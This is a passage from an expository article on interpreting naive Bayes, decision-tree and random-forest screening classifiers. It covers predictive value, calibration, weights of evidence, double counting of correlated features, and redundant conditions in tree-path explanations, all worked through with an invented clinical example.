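# Explaining naive Bayes, decision-tree and random-forest classifiers in clinical screening: what feature attributions can and cannot show

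## Screening classifiers and the questions an explanation can answer

A screening classifier is a statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to have an undiagnosed condition. It bases this estimate on features, which are recorded facts about the person such as a blood result or a questionnaire answer. Developers often choose one of three kinds of model. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies together the evidence from each feature, a decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest averages the results of many trees.

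Papers that present such tools often explain which features drove the results, commonly with feature attributions, which give a number for how much each feature contributed to a prediction or to the model's accuracy. A reader who sees glucose ranked first might conclude that glucose decided a certain patient's result, that the model relies on glucose in general, that glucose and the disease are associated in the data, or that high glucose causes the disease. These are separate claims, and the ranking supports some of them far better than others. Knowing what screening involves and how each of the three models makes predictions helps explain why.

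### Screening and its measures

Health services offer screening to people who feel well. The British government's guidance, *NHS screening explained*, compares screening to a sieve: most people pass through, and those who remain have a higher chance of the condition and can have further tests. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, contrasts screening tests, which are cheaper and less invasive but imperfect, with diagnostic tests, which doctors regard as definitive. A positive screening result is therefore a reason to refer someone, not a diagnosis. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026), most people who take part will never develop the condition. Before recommending a programme, the committee wants evidence that early treatment improves outcomes, as well as a promising test.

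The example from here on is an invented condition with a prevalence of 10%, meaning that one person in ten has it. People with the condition are called cases, and everyone else is called a non-case. A clinic records three yes-or-no features for each person.

| Feature | Share of cases with it | Share of non-cases with it | Cases with it, per 1,000 people | Non-cases with it, per 1,000 people | Share of people with it who are cases |
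|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 60% | 15% | 60 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 31% |
| Obesity | 50% | 25% | 50 of 100 | 225 of 900 | 18% |
| Family history | 40% | 20% | 40 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 18% |

The table does not show how the findings combine in one person. The calculations in this section assume that, among cases and among non-cases separately, having one finding does not change the probability of having the others.

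When high glucose alone is the screening test, its sensitivity, the share of cases who test positive, is 60%, and its specificity, the share of non-cases who test negative, is 85%. A patient who tests positive would want to know how likely they are to have the condition. This is the test's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, and neither sensitivity nor specificity gives it. Of the 195 people with high glucose, 60 have the condition, so the positive predictive value is about 31%. Trevethan traces the common confusion between sensitivity and predictive value to a reversed inference, like concluding that an animal with four legs is probably a dog because a dog probably has four legs.

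Bayes' theorem, in the form that *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* gives for screening, ties these measures together:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose the same glucose test moves to a population where only 1% have the condition. Among 10,000 people there are now 100 cases, 60 of them with high glucose, and 9,900 non-cases, 1,485 of them with high glucose. Only 60 of the 1,545 positive results are correct, about 4%. Nothing about the test has changed. (Sensitivity and specificity can themselves shift with the population and the study design, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, though most calculations hold them fixed.)

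Published classifiers can be tested on research data with a far higher proportion of disease than the population a clinic would screen. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, work through a data set of 270 heart patients, 44% of whom have heart disease. Their random forest flagged 38 of 90 test patients, and 35 of the 38 had the disease, a predictive value of 92%. If its sensitivity (87.5%) and specificity (94%) stayed the same, the predictive value would be about 62% in a population with 10% prevalence and about 13% at 1% prevalence. Study design can have a similar effect. In *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, 14–15% of patients in the top fifth of predicted risk were true positives when the data came from a cohort, a whole group of patients followed over time, compared with 49–64% when researchers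 had assembled cases and a comparison group. The two designs also produced different models, so prevalence may not account for the entire gap.

### How the three classifiers produce a score

Naive Bayes starts from the prevalence and multiplies it by how common each of the patient's findings is among cases. It does the same for non-cases, starting from the proportion of people without the disease. The score is the first product divided by the sum of the two. For a patient with all three findings, the product for cases is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.012 and the product for non-cases is 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.00675, so the score is 0.012 / 0.01875, or 64%. Absent findings also affect the score. For someone without high glucose, the multipliers are 0.40 for cases and 0.85 for non-cases. The model is "naive" because it treats features as independent among cases and among non-cases. *Robustness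 quantification* (2025) explains that this greatly reduces the data needed, since the developer can estimate each feature's frequency separately and ignore combinations. Thirty yes-or-no features have over a billion combinations. The assumption is rarely true of real patients, but the model can still do well. In *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models*, naive Bayes had the highest accuracy of the conventional machine-learning methods, 96%, on a breast-cancer data set of 569 observations, while methods that combine many models tended to beat it on strongly correlated mammography features.

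The algorithm that builds a decision tree starts with everyone in one group and picks the question that best separates cases from non-cases. In the running example that question is about glucose, which splits 1,000 people into a group with 31% cases and a group with 5%. (Obesity would give 18% and 7%.) The algorithm then repeats the search inside each new group, without revisiting earlier questions, until it meets a stopping rule. The final groups are called leaves, and a patient's score is the proportion of cases in their leaf. Suppose the tree has only one more question, about obesity, which applies only to people with high glucose. It then has three leaves: 47% for high glucose with obesity, 23% for high glucose without it, and 5% for everyone else. A patient with high glucose, obesity and a family history scores 47%, but the family history doesn't affect the score. Wright and colleagues'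 tree for heart disease has the same form. Its first split uses the result of a thallium stress test, which assesses blood flow to the heart muscle. Among patients with a normal result 22% had heart disease, compared with 74% of the others.

Single trees are unstable. Wright and colleagues warn that random samples from the same data can yield very different trees, and a random forest reduces this instability by averaging many trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of patients drawn with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and roughly a third not at all. At each split, the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features. The forest's score is the average of the trees' leaf proportions or, in some versions, the share of trees that classify the patient as a case. Without the restriction on features, one strong feature would form the first split in nearly every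 tree, and averaging such similar trees would reduce the variance little. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B. Adding trees shrinks only the second term, so the correlation must be reduced as well. In the running example, some trees would have to begin with obesity or family history because glucose was not among the features drawn. Because the score combines many trees, nobody can explain it by following a single path of questions.

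### Referral thresholds and calibration

To act on a score, a clinic needs a referral threshold, the score at or above which it offers further tests. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, not to optimise a statistic. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive, and a threshold of 20% up to four. With naive Bayes in the running example, the clinic refers 68 of every 100 cases and about 173 of every 900 non-cases at a 10% threshold, but only 42 cases and 54 non-cases at 20%. Sensitivity falls from 68% to 42%, while the predictive value rises from 28% to 44%. Because of such changes, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, insist that a risk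 model has no single sensitivity.

An explanation of a referral must include the clinic's threshold as well as each feature's contribution to the score. A patient whose only finding is high glucose scores 18%. The clinic with the lower threshold refers this patient and the clinic with the higher threshold does not, although the score and every feature's contribution to it are identical.

Comparing a score with a threshold makes sense only if the score is calibrated, meaning it matches observed frequencies. Wynants and colleagues write that if a model predicts a 30% risk of cancer for each of 100 women, one should expect to find 30 malignancies among them. Calibration is separate from discrimination, a model's ability to rank cases above non-cases. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5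 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues examined ADNEX, a model for judging whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its scores predicted.

When features overlap, naive Bayes counts the same evidence more than once, which makes its scores too extreme. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) therefore includes a correction step that learns from the training data how to map raw scores to more realistic probabilities. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, calibration is the performance measure that machine-learning prediction studies most often omit. Feature attributions don't make up for this omission, because they only divide the model's output among the features. If a model gives a 90% probability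 of disease to patients of whom 60% have it, the attributions can account for the 90% exactly and still leave the patient badly misinformed.

Well-calibrated classifiers can give the same patient different scores, so calibration does not determine a single correct score. Naive Bayes and the small tree do this in the running example, where 64% of people with all three findings are cases, compared with 47% of people with high glucose and obesity.

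### Four questions

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, draw on a distinction from the statistical literature between describing data, predicting outcomes and explaining what causes them. They argue that most so-called explanations of clinical models are descriptions. For feature attributions, it helps to separate four questions: what the model computed for this patient, which features it relies on overall, what pattern the data hold, and what causes the disease. An attribution can directly address either of the first two. It gives indirect evidence about the pattern in the data and, without further assumptions, no evidence about causes.

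A local explanation describes what the model computed for one patient. For the patient with all three findings, the small tree's local explanation includes glucose and obesity, and any sensible attribution for family history is zero. In naive Bayes, family history multiplies the product for cases by 0.40 and the product for non-cases by only 0.20, which doubles the ratio between them. Both explanations can be correct because they describe different models. A clinician who took either as a fact about the patient's body would have to explain why the two differ.

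A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population, including which features it relies on. Wright and colleagues computed both global and local explanations for a random forest on the heart data. For the global explanation, they shuffled one feature's values at a time among patients and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling the number of major blood vessels visible on an X-ray examination had the largest effect, raising the error rate by about 87%. The type of chest pain was also among the three most important features. For the local explanation, they used Shapley values, which divide one prediction among the features, on a patient with a predicted risk of 66%. That patient's chest-pain type lowered the score. A global ranking would not have revealed this, because it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, and it averages over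 people for whom the same feature has opposite effects.

Questions about the data are harder to settle with attributions. Carriero and colleagues reason that because a model learns patterns from its development data, explaining how the model works also describes those data. This is true of the patterns the model learned, but it can miss others. In the running example, family history is twice as common among cases as among non-cases, yet the small tree doesn't use it. A low attribution is therefore poor evidence that a feature is unrelated to the disease. The data may also misrepresent the population. In Wright and colleagues' forest, predicted heart risk fell between the ages of 30 and 43, which they put down to the scarcity of patients under 40 and to how the study selected its patients. Sometimes the recorded diagnosis comes from a rule that uses the same features, so the patterns the model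 learns partly reflect that rule.

The percentages in the running example's table could arise because high glucose produces the condition, because the condition raises glucose, or because a third factor causes both. In all three cases, a developer who trained a classifier on those percentages would get the same model and the same attributions.

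## Naive Bayes: a prediction as a sum of evidence

Naive Bayes is the easiest of the three classifiers to explain because each feature already contributes a separate term to its score. The model multiplies frequencies, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The terms describe the model's calculation exactly, but they measure the evidence correctly only if the model's independence assumption holds.

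### The additive form

Dividing the naive Bayes product for cases by the product for non-cases gives the odds of disease, p/(1 − p):

odds given the findings = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Each likelihood ratio (LR) is a finding's frequency among cases divided by its frequency among non-cases. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

log-odds given the findings = prior log-odds + w₁ + w₂ + …

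where w = ln(LR) is the finding's weight of evidence. A positive weight raises the probability of disease, a negative weight lowers it, and a finding equally common in both groups has a weight of zero. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, define a naive Bayes classifier by these numbers and a threshold alone. The running example has six weights, two for each feature.

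| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 4.00 | +1.386 |
| No high glucose | 0.47 | −0.754 |
| Obesity | 2.00 | +0.693 |
| No obesity | 0.67 | −0.405 |
| Family history | 2.00 | +0.693 |
| No family history | 0.75 | −0.288 |

At a prevalence of 10% the prior log-odds are ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.197. For a patient with high glucose, obesity and no family history, the sum (with rounded terms) is

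−2.197 + 1.386 + 0.693 − 0.288 = −0.405

and the probability is 1/(1 + e^0.405), or 40%. Glucose made the largest contribution, and the lack of a family history counted slightly against disease.

A finding adds the same amount to the log-odds in every patient, but the amount it adds to the probability depends on the patient's other findings. High glucose by itself raises the probability from 10% to 31%. If obesity and family history have already raised the probability to 31%, high glucose raises it to 64%. Explanations of naive Bayes therefore use the less familiar log-odds scale.

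The additive form restricts what the model can learn. With yes-or-no findings, the boundary between people the model refers and people it does not is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a straight line. *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (Peot, 2013) traces this result to 1961 and extends it to findings with more than two values. No set of weights could make the model refer people with exactly one of two findings but not those with both or neither. The model also cannot make obesity matter only in people with high glucose, as the small tree does.

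Weights explain the score, but they can change substantially without changing any decision. In Chan and Darwiche's example, a model combines three pregnancy tests and reports a pregnancy when the probability is at least 90%. Suppose the urine test becomes more reliable, missing 10% of pregnancies instead of 27% and giving false positives in 5% of women who are not pregnant instead of 10.7%. The weight of a positive result rises from 1.92 to 2.89, yet the model classifies every combination of results as before. The prior probability of pregnancy, 87% in the example, could also be anywhere from about 68% to 97% without changing any classification.

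### Balance sheets and nomograms

An evidence balance sheet lists findings that favour disease in one column and findings that oppose it in another. For the patient above, the entries are 1.386 and 0.693 in the first column and 0.288 in the second, and the sum starts from the prior log-odds. A nomogram shows the same sum graphically. Each feature has a line with its possible values marked according to their weights, and the reader adds up the points and finds the probability on a scale at the bottom.

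In 2004 Možina, Demšar and colleagues, in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, scaled the weights so that the largest became 100 points. On that scale, high glucose scores 100, obesity 50 and the lack of a family history −21. The total of 129 corresponds to a predicted probability of 40%. They also drew a confidence interval around each contribution, which a list of weights lacks. In their example, which used Titanic passengers, being female was worth 100 points, and the 95% confidence interval for a first-class woman's probability of survival was 0.87 to 0.92.

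In the early 1970s a team at the University of Leeds built a program that used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probabilities of several causes of acute abdominal pain. In its first trial the program was right more often than the senior clinicians, and other British hospitals later reported similar success. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, found much worse results for a program of this kind on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48–59% of cases and an amended version in 56–62%, while clinicians were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems using Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

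*Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems* (Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones, 1984) addressed another part of diagnosis in gastroenterology. It combined probabilistic diagnosis and expert systems with logistic discrimination, which estimates all the weights together instead of one at a time. In *Naive Bayesian Classifier and Continuous Attributes*, Kononenko (1992) noted that one advantage of naive Bayes is that its predictions can be explained as a sum of information gains. *Naive Bayesian-based nomogram for prediction of prostate cancer recurrence* (Demšar, Zupan and colleagues, 1999) presented the sum as a clinical nomogram. *Nomogram* in the Orange software draws such displays for both naive Bayes and logistic regression, and shows only the best-ranked features when there are too many. The hidden features still contribute to the score, so the visible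 points may not add up to it.

### Double counting

Suppose the clinic adds a second glucose test that copies the result of the first, so it adds no new information about the patient. The copy is positive in 60% of cases and 15% of non-cases, like the original, so naive Bayes still gives it the same weight, 1.386. For the patient with high glucose, obesity and no family history, the log-odds rise from −0.405 to 0.981. The odds quadruple, and the probability rises from 40% to 73%.

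The explanation now shows two separate glucose contributions of 1.386. This accurately describes the model, which did add 1.386 twice, but it counts the same evidence twice. A copied result should add nothing once the first is known. Comparing the explanation with the model's arithmetic would not reveal this mistake.

Double counting can also change who gets a referral. For a patient whose only finding is high glucose, the predicted risk rises from 18% to 47%, which is above the 20% threshold. For a patient with obesity and a family history but no high glucose, it falls from 17% to 9%, because the model also counts the absence of high glucose twice. After adding the redundant test, the clinic with the 10% threshold would no longer refer this patient.

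Correlation in the whole population does not by itself cause the problem. In the running example, 6.4% of people have both high glucose and obesity, compared with the 5.4% expected if the two were unrelated. The excess arises because both are common among cases. Among people with the same disease status, the association disappears, so naive Bayes handles the two features correctly. *Estimating Continuous Distributions in Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) describes the model as a network in which every arrow runs from the class (here, disease status) to a feature. The copied test needs an additional arrow from one glucose result to the other, which naive Bayes does not allow.

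A developer can look for such missing arrows by measuring conditional mutual information, I(A; B | Y), which is how much knowing feature A reduces uncertainty about feature B among people with the same disease status Y. In the example, it is zero for glucose and obesity and large for glucose and its copy. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* recommends it for checking the independence assumption. In a census data set used to predict salary, it singled out only one pair, race and native country.

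Možina and colleagues found a violation of the independence assumption in a different way, by comparing a naive Bayes nomogram with one for logistic regression. The two looked much alike except for the position of the Titanic's crew. Nearly all the crew were men and all were adults, so "crew" partly repeated the evidence from sex and age.

### Weighting, selection and recalibration

One remedy is to multiply each weight of evidence by a number between 0 and 1. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, whose main subject is a different kind of attribution, use a model of this form:

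log-odds given the findings = prior log-odds + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Setting a multiplier to zero removes the feature, so feature selection is a special case of weighting. They also cite a result showing that averaging many naive Bayes models, each with its own selection of features, amounts to using one model with multipliers.

With a multiplier of 0.5 for each glucose test, each contributes 0.693 and the patient's probability returns to 40%. Multipliers of 1 and 0 also give 40%, but attribute the whole contribution to the first test. The two versions give the same probability for every patient, so data cannot show which attribution is right. Weighting can correct the total contribution of a group of overlapping features, but it does not determine how to divide that total among them.

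Naive Bayes can classify well without these remedies. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) cites a 1989 comparison by Clark and Niblett in which naive Bayes did as well as rule-induction and decision-tree methods on medical data. Classification depends only on which side of a threshold the score falls, and an exaggerated score is often still on the correct side. The exaggeration matters more when a patient or clinician reads the score as a probability, or the weights as amounts of evidence.

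Recalibration corrects the probability without changing the weights. In the running example, adding the copied test does not change how the eight possible combinations of findings rank by score. A recalibration curve could therefore restore every probability exactly, including the one that rose from 40% to 73%. The balance sheet would still list glucose twice, and its total of 0.981 would no longer match the log-odds of the reported probability, which are −0.405.

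Shrinking all the contributions to fit the new total would create a different error. If the developer halves them, the two glucose entries correctly sum to 1.386, but the contribution of obesity falls to 0.347. Obesity had been counted only once, so its original weight was correct.

### Measurements, small counts and missing values

Clinical features are often measurements, and a developer must decide how to turn each number into a weight. One way is to divide the range into bins and treat each bin as a finding. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* uses two bins per measurement, split at the cut-off where a chi-square test gives the strongest evidence of association with the diagnosis. In its diabetes data, the cut-off for glucose was 127 mg/dL. Calculated from the study's frequencies, the weights are +1.08 to the log-odds for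 a reading of 128 and −0.79 for a reading of 127. Rising from 127 to 128 therefore multiplies the odds by about 6.5, but rising further to 171 doesn't change them. The 95% interval for the cut-off ran from 112 to 159, so a different sample could have put a reading of 140 in the lower bin.

Gaussian naive Bayes avoids the jump by assuming that the measurement follows a bell curve in each group. With mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ among cases, and μ₀ and σ₀ among non-cases, the weight of a reading x is

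w(x) = ln(σ₀/σ₁) + (x − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − (x − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²)

In the same diabetes data, glucose averaged 141 among cases and 110 among non-cases, with standard deviations of 32 and 26. These figures include some zeros that stand for missing readings. The formula gives a weight of −0.05 at 128 and 2.10 at 171, while the two-bin model gives 1.08 for both. A patient with a reading of 128 would therefore see glucose as the main reason for concern under the two-bin model but as irrelevant under the formula.

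A rare finding can have an infinite likelihood ratio. For example, if a finding occurs in 3 of 100 cases and none of 900 non-cases, its weight is infinite and overrides all other evidence. Developers prevent this by smoothing, which adds a small number to each count. Laplace smoothing adds 1 to the counts with and without the finding in each group, which gives a weight of 3.57. Adding 0.5 instead gives 4.13. The weight of a rare finding therefore depends partly on the constant the developer chooses.

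Ordinary findings have uncertain weights too. If the running example's percentages came from 1,000 people, Možina and colleagues' formula would give the glucose weight a 95% interval of 1.16 to 1.61. With 200 people, the interval would be 0.89 to 1.89, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio between 2.4 and 6.6.

Missing values are simpler to handle because naive Bayes can leave the feature out of the sum. An unknown result then contributes zero, whereas a negative result has its own weight. If nobody has asked the example patient about family history, the probability is 47%; the answer "no" lowers it to 40% and "yes" raises it to 64%. This approach assumes that a missing result is uninformative. When doctors order a test mainly for patients who worry them, the absence of an order is evidence, so the missing result should not contribute zero.

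### A model that clinicians can calculate by hand

The binarisation study tested its two-bin approach on three public data sets. Bernoulli naive Bayes is the version of naive Bayes for yes-or-no features. For heart disease, the study used a related version that keeps categories such as type of chest pain intact. Each person's score came from a model trained without that person's data. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme.

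| Data set | People | Features | AUROC | Slope before recalibration | Slope after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.800 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.984 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Heart disease | 918 | 11 | 0.919 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

None of nine other ways to choose the cut-offs gave a significantly better AUROC. The study found no significant difference between naive Bayes and other classifiers in many comparisons, and single decision trees often did worse. Some forests and neural networks did better, particularly on breast cancer.

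The breast-cancer results have the best ranking and the worst calibration, and double counting is a likely reason. The 30 features come from the same images and include three measures of size: radius, perimeter and area. By the study's percentages, a high value for any one of these multiplies the odds of malignancy by between 23 and 27. A naive Bayes model that treats the three as independent multiplies the odds by more than 16,000 when all three are high. The model can still rank tumours well, because large values on all three do indicate malignancy.

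The study's main argument for the model's interpretability is that a clinician can reproduce a prediction with a printed table and a calculator. In its example, the model gives a 97% probability of diabetes for a 54-year-old with nine pregnancies, a glucose of 171 and a body mass index of 45.4. Expressed as weights of evidence, the largest contributions are glucose (+1.08), pregnancies (+0.86), insulin (+0.63) and age (+0.58). Only skin thickness counts against diabetes. Age and number of pregnancies carry overlapping information, as do glucose and insulin, so the model may count some evidence twice.

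The 97% is also the score before recalibration. Applying the intercept and slope that the study reports for its raw diabetes scores would lower it to roughly 83%. The study's correction, beta calibration, replaces the log-odds with a·ln(p) + b·ln(1 − p) + c, where a, b and c are fitted numbers. Unless b = −a, the result is no longer a sum with one term per feature, so the worked example does not give the clinician both that sum and a better-calibrated probability.

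The study's stated limitations include its use of only benchmark data, with no outside group of patients, and cut-offs that depend on the sample. The study did not test whether clinicians find the tables intuitive or useful. According to the paper, the difference in disease rates above and below a cut-off is not a definitive measure of a feature's importance, because correlated features can change one another's apparent contributions. As in other research data, the proportion of people with the condition was high, from 35% to 55%.

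### Weight of evidence for other models

The weight of evidence does not require independent features. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use a general version to explain models of any kind, including random forests. It takes the findings in order and weighs each one given those before it:

w(second finding | first finding) = ln(P(second | first, case) / P(second | first, non-case))

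For the copied glucose test, both probabilities are 1, so the weight is zero and the double counting disappears. However, the order now matters, because whichever glucose test comes first receives the full 1.386 and the other nothing. The paper suggests using known relationships among the features to choose an order, or else choosing at random or sorting by the size of the weights.

Their method can group related features and, when there are many possible diagnoses, rule out a few at a time. An explanation might first show why the model predicted viral rather than bacterial disease, and then why it predicted flu rather than another virus. Most models do not calculate the necessary probabilities, so a second model has to estimate them from the first model's predictions. If that is too difficult, the method uses the naive Bayes approximation. The explanation may then count overlapping features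 twice even when the original model does not.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues checked the estimates on a Gaussian naive Bayes model because its true weights are known. The estimates became more accurate with more data and less accurate with more features. But the estimating model made the same independence assumption, so the experiment could not measure how large the errors would be when that assumption is false.

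They also watched ten machine-learning practitioners use the explanations on a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, most participants answered the questions about the model successfully, and seven of the ten accurately explained why it had ruled out certain categories. Two gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value. Ten people are too few for statistical conclusions, and the study does not show how clinicians would fare with patients' results.

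Participants had the most difficulty with prior probabilities. Seven struggled with them in the tutorial, and most ended up ignoring them or using them incorrectly, although they could still answer the later questions for which priors mattered. The same mistake would be serious in screening, where the condition is usually rare. Leaving out the prior log-odds of −2.197 would raise the example patient's predicted probability from 40% to 86%.

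## If-then explanations: tree paths and rules taken from forests

A decision tree explains each patient's result by the conditions on the path from the first question to the leaf. Clinicians can read this path without arithmetic, and it accurately records which questions the tree used. It can still mislead, because it often includes conditions that made no difference to the decision. A random forest has no single path, so an if-then explanation requires a further calculation, which can introduce errors.

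### Growing a tree and reading a path

Tree-growing algorithms commonly choose each question using Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of cases in a group. Impurity is zero when everyone in the group has the same disease status and highest when half are cases. The running example's 1,000 people have an impurity of 0.180. Splitting them by glucose lowers the average impurity, weighted by group size, to 0.159. Obesity lowers it only to 0.175 and family history to 0.176, so glucose becomes the tree's first question, or root. For a measurement, the algorithm also compares possible cut-offs. It chooses the best immediate split each time and never checks whether a weaker first question would allow better ones later.

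Some trees in a random forest start with a different feature. Suppose one starts with family history. It refers people with a family history if their glucose is high, and people without one only if they have high glucose and obesity. These decisions match a 20% referral threshold.

| Path | People per 1,000 | Share who are cases | Decision | Conditions that are enough for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
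| Family history, high glucose | 51 | 47% | Refer | Family history, high glucose |
| Family history, no high glucose | 169 | 9% | Do not refer | No high glucose |
| No family history, high glucose, obesity | 45 | 40% | Refer | High glucose, obesity |
| No family history, high glucose, no obesity | 99 | 18% | Do not refer | No family history, no obesity |
| No family history, no high glucose | 636 | 4% | Do not refer | No high glucose |

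The tree refers a patient with high glucose and obesity whether or not they have a family history. If they have none, their path contains three conditions: high glucose, obesity and no family history. The third is redundant, but a reader could take it as a reason for the referral. That would get the evidence backwards, because in naive Bayes the lack of a family history has a weight of −0.288, which counts against disease.

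Four of the five paths contain a redundant condition, and 949 of the 1,000 people follow one of those four. For example, the path for someone with high glucose, no obesity and no family history includes "high glucose", but the tree would not refer them whatever their glucose result.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A sufficient reason is a set of the patient's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and from which nothing can be removed without losing that guarantee. Write v for the patient's values, x for those of any possible patient, and κ for the model's decision. A set of features S guarantees the decision if

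for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A contrastive explanation shows what would have to differ for the decision to change. It is a set of features that can change the decision if their values change while the rest stay fixed, again with no unnecessary features. For the patient with high glucose, obesity and no family history, glucose alone is one such explanation and obesity alone is another. If the clinic had recorded the patient as not obese, the tree would not have referred them. This describes the effect of changing an input to the model, so it does not show that losing weight would lower the patient's risk.

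A patient may have several sufficient reasons. Someone with all three findings has two, "high glucose and obesity" and "high glucose and a family history", but their path shows only the one with family history. Their contrastive explanations are glucose alone, and obesity and family history together. The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A sufficient reason is a set that includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation and would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

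*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds a sufficient reason by testing the conditions on a path one at a time. It frees a feature to take any value, then searches the tree, following every branch at questions about free features. If the search reaches a leaf with a different decision, the feature is necessary and the algorithm fixes it again. Otherwise the feature stays free.

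For the patient with three conditions, the algorithm first frees family history. Glucose is high and the patient is obese, so both branches lead to a referral and family history stays free. Freeing either glucose or obesity makes a "do not refer" leaf reachable, so the algorithm fixes each again and returns "high glucose and obesity".

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, because the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. Its answer contains no unnecessary features, but another sufficient reason may be shorter. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

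A sufficient reason guarantees the decision but not the score. Among people with high glucose and obesity, the tree gives a score of 47% to those with a family history and 40% to those without, so family history still matters to a clinician who reads the percentage. Sufficient reasons also depend on the threshold. At 10%, the tree would refer everyone with high glucose and nobody else, so high glucose alone would be the sufficient reason for every referral.

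### How often paths contain redundant conditions

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva grew trees on 67 public data sets using the programs Interpretable AI (IAI), which aims to produce readable trees, and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI). They limited the IAI trees to six levels of questions. On average, 32.1% of paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant feature. The table gives the IAI results for six medical data sets.

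| Data set | Paths in the tree | Test accuracy | Paths with redundancy | Average share of features redundant on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (heart-c) | 22 | 65% | 36% | 22% |
| Heart disease (heart-h) | 19 | 59% | 31% | 24% |
| Heart imaging (spect) | 23 | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| Thyroid disease (ann-thyroid) | 31 | 97% | 25% | 36% |
| Skin disease (dermatology) | 17 | 90% | 23% | 21% |
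| Lymph-node imaging (lymphography) | 31 | 76% | 35% | 21% |

Outside medicine, the share of redundant paths ranged from zero in a tree for recognising handwritten digits to 86% in a tree for rating cars. Counting paths does not show how many patients are affected. The paper also reports the share of possible combinations of feature values that fall on redundant paths, which averaged 20.1% for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. This share does not give the number of patients either, because some combinations are far more common than others. In the running example, redundant paths cover six of the eight combinations and 95% of the people.

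Deep trees had the most needlessly long explanations. One path in an ITI tree for thyroid disease had a length of 40, although its sufficient reasons used only five or six features. Izza and colleagues also examined trees in textbooks and earlier papers. In one tree from a medical application, 65% of the 20 paths were redundant, and some paths had contradictory conditions that no patient could meet.

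Even a well-built tree can have redundant paths. Suppose a clinic refers anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Any tree for this policy has a path on which nine signs are absent and the tenth is present, although the tenth alone is enough for a referral. A similar problem arises in the running example, where a referral requires high glucose and either obesity or a family history. A patient with all three findings can follow only one path, so another path must exclude them by adding "no family history" or "no obesity". Reordering the questions cannot remove the redundancy. Izza and colleagues found that 55–75% of paths were redundant even in trees that optimisation programs had designed to be both accurate and small.

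For the IAI trees, removing the redundant conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one. Software that displays a patient's path could therefore also display a sufficient reason with little extra computing time.

### Unstable roots, absent features and cut-offs

Small changes in the training data can alter a tree, so its top feature may not be the most important one in the disease, and the features it leaves out may not be irrelevant. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) cites an observation by Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, that randomly removing only 2–3% of the data can produce a quite different tree.

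This happens because the algorithm must choose one feature at each split, even when another would reduce impurity almost as much. Suppose the clinic in the running example did not measure glucose. Obesity would become the root, because it reduces impurity by 0.0051, compared with 0.0038 for family history. If four obese cases without a family history were missing from the 1,000 people, the reductions would be 0.0040 for obesity and 0.0041 for family history, so family history would become the root instead. A new sample could easily differ by that much, because the expected number of such cases is 30, with a standard deviation of about five. Every later question applies to the groups that the root creates, so changing the root can change every path.

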